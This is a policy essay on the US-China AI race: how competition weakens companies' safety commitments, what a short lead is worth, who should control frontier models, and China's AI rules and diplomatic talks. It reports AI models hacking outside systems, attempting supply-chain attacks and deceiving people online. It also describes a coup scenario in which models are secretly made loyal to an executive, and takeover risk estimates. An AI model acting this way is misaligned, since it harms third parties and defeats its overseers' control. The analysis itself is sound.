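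This is direct evidence that competition weakens safety promises, although Anthropic was asking for regulation and had an interest in blaming the lack of it. Its argument is only partly convincing, because in Gan's model a single careful company still lowers the danger, though by much less than a rule would. Anthropic could reply that the model treats all companies as equally skilled at safety, whereas a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over the others. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", so rivals' actions are now formally part of the policy.

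OpenAI has gone less far. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a highly capable model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to:

1. confirm that the risks had really changed,
2. admit publicly that it was making an adjustment,
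3. judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. The third condition is a serious limit if OpenAI applies it strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met, at a time when a competitor was taking its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

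GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these documents became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. A law that makes a company publish its own safety plan gives less protection if competition leads the company to write a weaker one.

Evidence on testing is more mixed. The Decoder cites reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Automated tests may explain part of that, since they can do in hours what once took people weeks. In 2026 the leading companies became more cautious in some ways. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held Mythos back for months.

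So competition has more clearly weakened companies' safety promises than their safety practices. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI models attacked outside computers or got around their restrictions. Companies seem to slow down when a danger is visible and could harm them directly, as the theoretical models predict. That tendency offers little protection if the first sign of a danger is a catastrophe.

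### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives some support to Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead, because the leading team's safety level rises with its margin over the nearest rival. But for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the nearest rival is another American company, often only a few months behind. If the American lead over China doubled, none of them would gain time on the others. They could use the extra months for safety only if something stopped them from racing each other.

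A company well ahead of all its rivals might not slow down either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses only when it expects its rival to catch up and then keep to a safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the pause would have to last so long that the leader prefers to keep racing and preserve its lead.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risk of AI takeover at Redwood Research, thinks the length of the lead matters a great deal. He puts the overall chance that AI systems with the wrong goals take power at around 40%. He would put it at around 20% if Anthropic led by three months, which he considers an optimistic case for the company. He would expect a much lower risk if a company had a lead of two or three years and used it well for safety, but he doubts any company will have such a lead. Gan quotes him as putting the risk at 75% if developers make almost no effort on safety.

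These are one researcher's judgements, and many others give lower numbers. But if Greenblatt's figures are right, a lead of a few months may not be enough. On those figures, a careful company with a three-month lead would still run a one-in-five risk of disaster, so the lead would have to be years long, and the company would have to use that time to reduce the risk.

He also considers a leader that uses only as much compute as its rival to make models more capable, and uses the rest for safety. That would slow progress and allow much more safety research. But he fears that AI may already be automating research when slowing down is most valuable. Progress could then be so fast that cutting compute to a fifth or a tenth would gain little time.

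Governments may also never decide that the lead is big enough. Qian found nobody in Washington who could name a sufficient lead, and thinks the policies favoured there imply that a larger lead is always better. The United States could enlarge its lead by pushing its own AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, but it would then be trying to gain time for safety by speeding up the development it fears.

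Qian's criticism applies to a lead with no planned use. A government could avoid the problem by deciding in advance what it would do with the time, for example by passing a law that starts a fixed delay once models reach a certain level of ability.

### When a rule helps the companies it binds

A rule that slows companies down can make them better off even by their own narrow standards. Under Gan's formula, the rule that delays three companies by up to 12 months would roughly double their expected payoff. It would raise their chance of surviving the period from 25% to 53%, while the extra year of waiting would reduce that payoff by only about 3%. If the danger of racing is 25% rather than 75%, the best common rule raises the payoff by about a fifth. The formula ignores what companies earn from customers in the meantime, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

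If the danger is low enough, firms gain nothing from a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's first case, both firms do better by racing, and a rule that slowed them would only cost them money. People who think the risk of catastrophe is tiny are therefore consistent when they say companies don't need a common rule. The public might still want one, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

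The case for a rule is strongest in the middle range, where each company would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. A law can give them that assurance if it limits the speed of development as well as setting safety procedures, covers every company close enough to take the lead, and lets inspectors see unreleased models. Exempting a company just behind the leaders would encourage it to overtake them.

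Such a rule also works without reducing the number of companies. In Gan's table, three companies under the 12-month rule are safer than two companies racing, which is a reason to prefer a speed limit to mergers or to licences that keep newcomers out. Antitrust law is still an obstacle if companies agree on the limit themselves. Gan suggests treating joint standards on safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

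A domestic rule does not bind China, so it can only give companies as much time as China needs to catch up. A delay of a few weeks or months for each new model could fit within that limit. Greenblatt thinks years of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, but that could not fit unless China slowed down as well.

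## Does it matter who controls the most capable models?

People who say that America can slow down only until China catches up assume that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of hurrying. Bessent is sure of it, and Amodei, who wants to slow down, shares much of that fear. Whether they are right depends on what a country can do with a lead of a few months, who would decide how to use it, and whether people could control the models at all.

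### What a few months' lead is worth

The clearest evidence comes from hacking. In December 2026 AISI published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take over the administrator's account in the network's research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, new in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

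The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up let the models reach inner systems without first breaking through the outer ones. A pass-or-fail result on one network also exaggerates the difference between two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of attacks on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

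These are still large gains for one generation. AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra in September, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that had such a model first could break into foreign networks and leave backdoors that might still work after its rivals caught up. It could also repair its own systems first. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had averaged per month in 2025.

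The advantage fades as other countries' models improve. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. So a lead of a few months can matter in hacking, but only if the leader uses it to break into other networks or secure its own.

Other military gains probably take longer, though Anthropic claims that a government could field a new targeting or drone-swarm capability in "weeks, not years", and reports that the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a country with 100 million virtual geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. He compares a war between such a country and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. But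 most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months.

The economic gain depends on how widely people use the models. A leading country's companies can sell the best models abroad, and its own scientists and firms can use them first. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research on chips, medicines and materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in those fields too. But firms need time to change how they work. If a country's models are six months ahead of a rival's but its firms take two years longer to adopt them, the country is 18 months behind in using AI.

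Anthropic expects the leading countries to have power over standards, but that power takes even longer to gain. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to outsiders, coordinate safety rules, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. The better the coalition's technology, the more a country loses by staying out. But to draw countries in, a lead would have to last for years, because governments need time to negotiate, and be large enough that outsiders could not simply use free Chinese models instead.

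### Does wide use or rapid self-improvement decide national power?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people exaggerate the value of a lead in inventing a technology. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes his view that great powers depend on their capacity to spread a technology as well as to invent it, and that China is much worse at spreading technology than people commonly think. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has giant cloud companies.

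Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics. He expects AI to spread slowly too, even if it can write software by itself. In an experiment at OpenAI, three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work well. If three engineers at a leading AI company had to change their work that much, Ding argues, a whole army or economy will need far longer to adapt.

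One of his readers objected that he barely considers that AI might improve massively in a short time. That is a serious gap in his argument. If development speeds up at the end as sharply as it does in Gan's simulation, a small lead becomes a large difference in ability. AI that could do most office work could also do much of the reorganising that slowed earlier technologies. The Zero Energy results also support the objection, because a model that can break into a network by itself is immediately useful to an attacker.

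Recursive self-improvement would not make every short lead decisive, though. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if countries keep expanding it without agreeing to slow down. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That is a real advantage, but armies often face opponents whose weapons are five years newer. For six months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 50 times as fast as usual, and factories would have to turn new designs into weapons almost at once.

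A single breakthrough could matter more than generally better technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. A country that managed either might no longer fear nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence designed them, and other researchers expect spies to copy any advantage quickly. But fear of a breakthrough could itself make a country quicker to attack in a crisis.

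### An authoritarian state

Anthropic worries about a Chinese lead partly because AI could strengthen a dictatorship. Dictators depend on police, soldiers and officials to watch and punish people. If AI did that work, a government could control far more people with fewer officers and officials. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and says that Chinese exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

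China's surveillance system in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what its government is willing to do, but weaker evidence that the United States must lead in AI, because China built that system without the best models in the world. A government can watch its own citizens with AI that is six months behind. An American lead would protect people outside China if it stopped Beijing from coercing other countries, but it would do little for people in Xinjiang.

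Ding takes AI surveillance seriously but doubts that a Chinese lead would spread authoritarian rule around the world. He quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the existing internet did not liberate China, Russia and Iran, and expect a Chinese-style internet to be no more effective at making other governments repressive. The comparison is imperfect, because a machine that replaces police officers would help a ruler more directly than a set of internet standards would.

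China's leaders might also get early access to whatever Chinese companies build. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding sees some validity in this argument because China's rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI companies. But the rules are vague about who must report and which flaws count, and one study casts doubt on whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

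No independent court or opposition party can overrule China's leaders. Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies take less care. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures come from a competitor of the Chinese companies, and the CAISI result concerns misuse by customers, so it is weak evidence of who would be better at preventing loss of control.

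### A democratic government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He thought a healthy lead would let the country spend some months on safety at the critical moment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligent systems would do what people intend.

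That last criticism no longer quite describes the government's whole policy, since Trump signed an order on testing in June and the White House Accord in September. But neither sets binding limits on developers. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how well the government that inherits the lead would use it, and nobody in Washington has published a plan for doing so.

A democracy could also turn that power on its own citizens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation in Oxford, explains how a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. AI systems could remove that obstacle in several steps:

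1. Fear of a foreign rival pushes the armed forces to replace soldiers with robots quickly.
2. The president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do when an order is illegal.
3. The president gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.
4. If workers go on strike in protest, AI takes over their jobs.

A president who wanted to seize power with military AI would need AI much more capable than today's, and robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought thinks a president might not need many robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. In this scenario, the government deploys military AI before anyone has worked out proper safeguards because it fears losing to China.

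Some Americans want the government to run frontier development itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that equals people at every kind of mental work. A single project would end the race between American companies, and it could be better protected from spies. The think tank RAND found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. But Forethought considers a single project much riskier than several, because a few people would control far better AI than anyone else has. It advises governments to avoid centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers.

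A careful design could reduce the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea, but sets out what one would need:

- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse the training of each new model.
- Staff as well as leaders could stop the work in an emergency.
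- Internal auditors would check the people who manage the risks, and a protected channel would let staff object anonymously.
- Leaders would plan in advance for stolen weights, foreign threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

She also wants the project to remain free to give up the goal of building such AI quickly if it can't be done safely. That would be the hardest part to keep, because a project that Congress created to beat China would have trouble announcing that it had given up that aim.

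Amodei suggests protections that would apply whether or not the government ran the project. Courts could have the power to switch off autonomous weapons, the law could ban such weapons inside the United States, and citizens in a dispute with the government could have AI as good as the government's. Forethought proposes that the military buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Democracies are better placed than China to adopt such rules because they already have courts, elections and a free press. But they would have to do so before the technology arrives, since a leader with an obedient robot army would have little reason to accept the rules.

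### A few private companies

A few American companies currently control the best models, within limits set by law. A chief executive could use these models to gain influence over an army. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI. The chief executive secretly tells those systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. The armed forces eventually buy some of these systems without knowing about the loyalty. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, so part of this scenario is possible now.

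Employees are one of the main restraints on a company, because they can refuse to do something or report it to the press. A company that automates its research loses that restraint. Rival companies are another restraint. If several companies have equally good models, no single chief executive has abilities that nobody else can match, and outside experts have good AI to help them look for hidden loyalties in a company's models.

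This conflicts with the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry with fewer firms is safer. Merging the companies would reduce the danger of a careless race but increase the danger that someone seizes power. This is another reason to prefer a common speed limit over a merger or a single national project, since a speed limit leaves several companies to check each other.

Amodei says AI will soon be so powerful that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of it. He compares the danger to the East India Company, which became something like a state. His company, Anthropic, has a trust independent of its shareholders that is supposed to hold it to its mission. The Decoder reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants. The critics have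 a point, because a company that earns money from a government is less likely to restrain it. Outside auditors and laws would be a stronger check than a company's own trust.

### Everyone, through open-weight models

If anyone can download a powerful model, no president or chief executive has exclusive use of it. Open-weight models also let a university, a small country or a newspaper examine AI and keep using it even if an American company cuts off access. They are the simplest answer to Forethought's concern that a few people could have abilities that everyone else lacks.

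Developers cannot take back a model after releasing its weights, and users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic cites an independent test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than American frontier models did. Developers can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI tested this on AI models of proteins in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that further training might undo the effect.

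How much it matters who controls the most capable models depends on the kind of danger. In hacking, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. In biology, Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage. A new virus could spread long before anyone had a vaccine, so attackers would still have the advantage if both sides had the same tools.

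Open models also spread power less evenly than they seem to. The best ones are several months behind the frontier, so the leading companies would still be ahead during a burst of recursive self-improvement. Compute is unevenly distributed too, so a government with a million chips could run vast numbers of copies of the same open model while an ordinary user runs one. Forethought recommends sharing access to the best models with several independent groups, which would prevent a monopoly without letting everyone remove the safeguards.

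### The view from Beijing, and from countries that lead in nothing

An American lead can look as threatening to China as a Chinese lead looks to Washington. The United States restricts China's access to chips, the US government talks about global dominance, and Amodei wants a coalition that countries would lose out by not joining. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Chinese officials who share this view have the same reason to hurry that Sacks gives Americans.

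In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one side arms itself for protection, and the other sees a threat and arms itself too. Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of an AI race could start one in this way. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such an effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government could hide its plans, and China is clearly trying to become a leading AI power. But if Americans say that coming second would be fatal, Chinese readers are likely to believe them.

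One danger is war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage may prefer to strike first. Data centres and chip factories would be obvious targets, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues accept that attacking a nuclear power's AI programme would be an extreme step, and that politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to risk it. The risk of an attack would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

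Most countries will not lead in AI no matter who wins the race, so for them the question is which suppliers they depend on and on what terms. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, calls this a matter of national security and "democratic power". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports his argument that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, British voters cannot either.

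Britain has reasons to prefer an American lead. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. American companies let AISI test major models before release, and frontier AI has helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in British government systems. But when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models in June, allied countries lost access too. A country in Britain's position gains most from having several suppliers and some open models in reserve, even if it would prefer an ally to have the best one.

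Countries with no AI company of their own bear the consequences of a careless race that they cannot slow down. An engineered virus or a swarm of AI agents attacking computers would not stop at the border of the country where it began. Because these countries face such risks but gain less from speed, they have a stronger interest in safety rules.

### If nobody can steer the models

Comparing who might control the most capable models assumes that someone can control them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep authoritarian states from dominating the world through AI, but she also thinks that powerful, uncontrolled AI could be extremely dangerous whichever country builds it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system might itself end up in charge, in which case Chinese and American leaders would be equally unable to stop it. The system would not have to hate people, only to pursue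 a goal that required resources people also need.

Nobody has built such a system, but today's models do things their developers did not want. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and ITPro reports that four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The NCSC said in August 2026 that some models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". These incidents caused limited harm, and most models do what people ask most of the time. But the companies that built these models are based in a democracy and have large safety teams, so developing a model in a democracy does not guarantee that its developer can control it.

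Who leads could still affect the chance of losing control of AI, because some developers are more careful than others. Anthropic's figures on Chinese safety testing suggest that American companies are more careful. That difference could shrink or disappear if American companies removed safeguards to stay ahead of China, which would weaken the safety argument for keeping the lead.

Successful safety research makes it matter more who controls the most capable models. If developers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, the danger of losing control of it falls, but a dictator or a power-hungry chief executive could rely on it completely. Forethought therefore wants models to refuse to help with a coup, even when their owners order them to.

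### Which beliefs make the leader's identity important?

| Question | Who leads matters more if | Who leads matters less if |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does better AI bring power? | Within months, through hacking, a military breakthrough or recursive self-improvement | Over many years, as firms and armies learn to use it |
| How quickly do rivals catch up? | The leader can pull away or stop them | Copying and open models spread abilities within months |
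| Can people steer the models? | Yes, and the models obey whoever owns them | No, or only by luck |
| What restrains the leader at home? | Courts, elections and rival companies still work against a government or company with powerful AI | AI lets a president or chief executive escape them |
| How careful is each leader? | One would take much more care than the other | Fear of losing makes both hurry |

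Bessent's view that nothing else would matter requires answers close to those in the middle column in nearly every row. Ding mostly gives the answers in the right-hand column on speed, so he sees little reason to treat a Chinese lead in models as an emergency. People who expect AI to escape control may agree with Bessent that a short lead would be decisive, but they care more about how carefully the leader acts than about its nationality.

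Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think that a lead of a few months could settle which country is more powerful. But it also means that AI would be improving faster than people could check it, which makes loss of control more likely. If the chance of losing control were 75%, as in the example Gan uses, the winner's nationality would decide how AI was used in only one case in four. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement therefore has more reason than anyone else to worry about a Chinese lead, and also more reason to want the United States to be careful while it is ahead.

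## Would China slow down too?

People who want American companies to keep developing AI at full speed usually assume that Chinese companies would do the same. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed their government's approval before offering a chatbot to the public, a delay that American companies don't face. But that approval mainly concerns what chatbots say, and Beijing has rejected calls to limit how fast AI improves. Beijing is talking to Washington about the dangers, though, and several people have proposed ways for the two countries to slow down together.

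### What China requires of its AI companies

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. Sheehan traces them back to 2021, when officials started with the algorithms that recommend videos and news and went on to restrict deepfakes. The most important regulation followed the launch of ChatGPT and took effect in mid-2023. Before a company offers a generative AI model to the public, it has to:

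1. screen the training data for forbidden content,
2. ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power" or age discrimination, and get "correct" answers to at least 90% of them, and
3. register the model with the government and wait for regulators to let it go ahead.

Officials decide what counts as correct. A truthful account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be a wrong answer.

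The Chinese regulation demands much more than anything Trump has signed. Among the bills in Congress, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest, since it would require approval before release. But like other pre-release testing requirements, the Chinese regulation does not stop a company from working on its next model while it waits for approval.

Newer rules cover other harms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Sheehan adds that officials have turned their attention to psychological harm to users and jobs lost to AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time.

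China has done less about the dangers that worry Amodei. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a security institute in Geneva, reports that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has created a separate tier for advanced systems. Its threshold is near 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. The article also reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has worked with the consultancy Concordia on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. The article promotes a proposed global compact, so its author has a reason to look for agreement. The lab's framework does not bind other developers, and few leading Chinese developers publish safety evaluations.

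### Did China catch up under heavier rules?

Sheehan argues that China's record disproves the claim that a country must choose between regulating AI and competing in it. The 2023 regulation did at first make some companies wait several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. China's best models were already far behind American ones when the regulation took effect, and the gap looked likely to widen, but within two years Chinese companies were releasing competitive models. Sheehan doesn't think the regulation caused this improvement.

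China's AI rules are mostly about speech. Teaching a chatbot to avoid politics doesn't make it worse at programming, and a company whose chatbot fails the speech test can add a filter and try again. A test for hacking ability could be harder to pass, because a model that is good at writing software is often good at attacking it too. China's experience is therefore better evidence of how much waiting for approval slows companies than of what happens when they can't get it.

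Enforcement is also flexible. Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, leave details to technical standards that companies help to write, and revise the rules later. Sheehan thinks there is something to learn from this. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, and years of meetings with companies made them more competent and their demands more reasonable. He thinks CAISI could learn in the same way by testing models with American developers. But an American agency has to follow published procedures and defend its decisions in court. These requirements make it slower to change a bad rule, but they also make it harder for officials to excuse a favoured company.

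The Chinese government both restricts and helps its AI companies. State funds invest in AI and chips, and some cities give companies vouchers to pay for compute. An American law that imposed similar restrictions without similar help might hold American companies back more than China's rules hold back Chinese ones.

The most serious objection is that China was behind the United States. Chinese developers who lost a few months to the censors could make up some of the time by learning from newer American models. A leader has nobody ahead to learn from, so the same delay could set it back further. China also has not fully caught up. The gap on Epoch AI's index was widest almost a year after the regulation took effect, and most estimates still put China several months behind.

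Sheehan's example still refutes the strongest form of the argument, that making companies get approval before release must ruin a country's AI industry. But it doesn't show how much the same rule would set back the United States.

### What does China want from AI?

The Chinese government would have strong reason to exploit an American pause if it were racing to build superintelligence, but it would have less to gain from rushing ahead if it mainly wanted more productive factories.

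Most public evidence suggests that China is focusing on using AI in factories. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet wants use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for adoption, not for building the most capable model. The Bulgarian news report *Китай отговори* (Vesti.bg) also describes Beijing as backing companies such as Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek to raise industrial productivity.

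Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said for years that he wants to build AI that equals people at every kind of mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025. The government could adopt their aim if it believed that AI would determine which country is more powerful, so its present plans are weak evidence of how it would behave during a long American pause. China's shortage of chips is a more dependable limit on its progress than those plans.

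Chinese security officials see dangers in AI. Vesti.bg cites the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who warned that misuse could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. The first two dangers are threats to Communist Party rule, and a party worried about losing control of its citizens might also worry about losing control of AI. But the same report describes China's leaders as treating security at home and competition abroad as separate matters, imposing strict rules on Chinese companies while rejecting limits from outside.

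### How Beijing answered the call for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry criticised Amodei within two days of his call for a slowdown in September 2026. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

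Beijing was responding to an essay in which Amodei proposed talks with China but also asked the United States to keep its best chips from Chinese companies. He had also written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry had replied that Washington wanted a monopoly on AI. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, says Beijing has an obvious question: if America wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

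Beijing's response shows that China won't accept a slowdown that preserves an American lead, but nobody has yet tested whether it would accept equal limits.

The Chinese government has its own proposals for international AI rules. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI among developing countries and presents China as a champion of open-source models. According to Semafor, China's top diplomat spoke in 2026 of "accelerating" the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. Such a body could give poorer countries more influence and more access to AI, but China's support for open models is not a call for slower progress.

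Trump has used China's attitude as a reason not to act. Before Xi's visit in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious at the White House, where he spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

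### What Trump and Xi put in writing

The talks began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* says both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. That month Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists all eight outcomes that China published after the September summit, and the protocol is not among them.

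The September list does include a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House published the same two items. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war.

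The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The public record of what they agreed there is much thinner:

| Step | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September) | Both governments' written lists |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments' written lists |
| Sharing methods of testing models before release (November) | Bessent's speech before the summit, as something he expected |
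| Keeping AI under human control (November) | China's written account, as a remark by Xi |
| A human role in every major military operation (November) | Bessent's television interview |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (November) | Trump's comments to reporters, without details |

The speech, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is the only November item that mentions testing advanced models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records one agreement from Shenzhen, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump told reporters that Xi also wanted moderate safety rules. That is hard to reconcile with his speech to Pacific leaders against regulation the same week.

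The military understanding is the most specific of the November items. Bessent told CNBC that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. But no written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human who approves an AI's recommendation in three seconds is technically involved but has little time to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, whom VOA interviewed, fears that commanders under pressure will rely on the machine unless the two sides define which decisions people must make. Both armies want to move faster with AI. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

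Nothing on either government's list limits how fast companies develop AI. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead. The talks are still evidence that both governments accept some shared danger, and they begin the contacts that a larger agreement would need.

### Two proposals for going further

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members, which include the United States and China, to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Xi already talks about human control of AI, so China might well sign. The disclosure of incidents and the independent checks would be the most valuable parts, if countries let outsiders carry them out. But a government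 could accept all of these principles without slowing its companies.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors from each country check that the other is complying.

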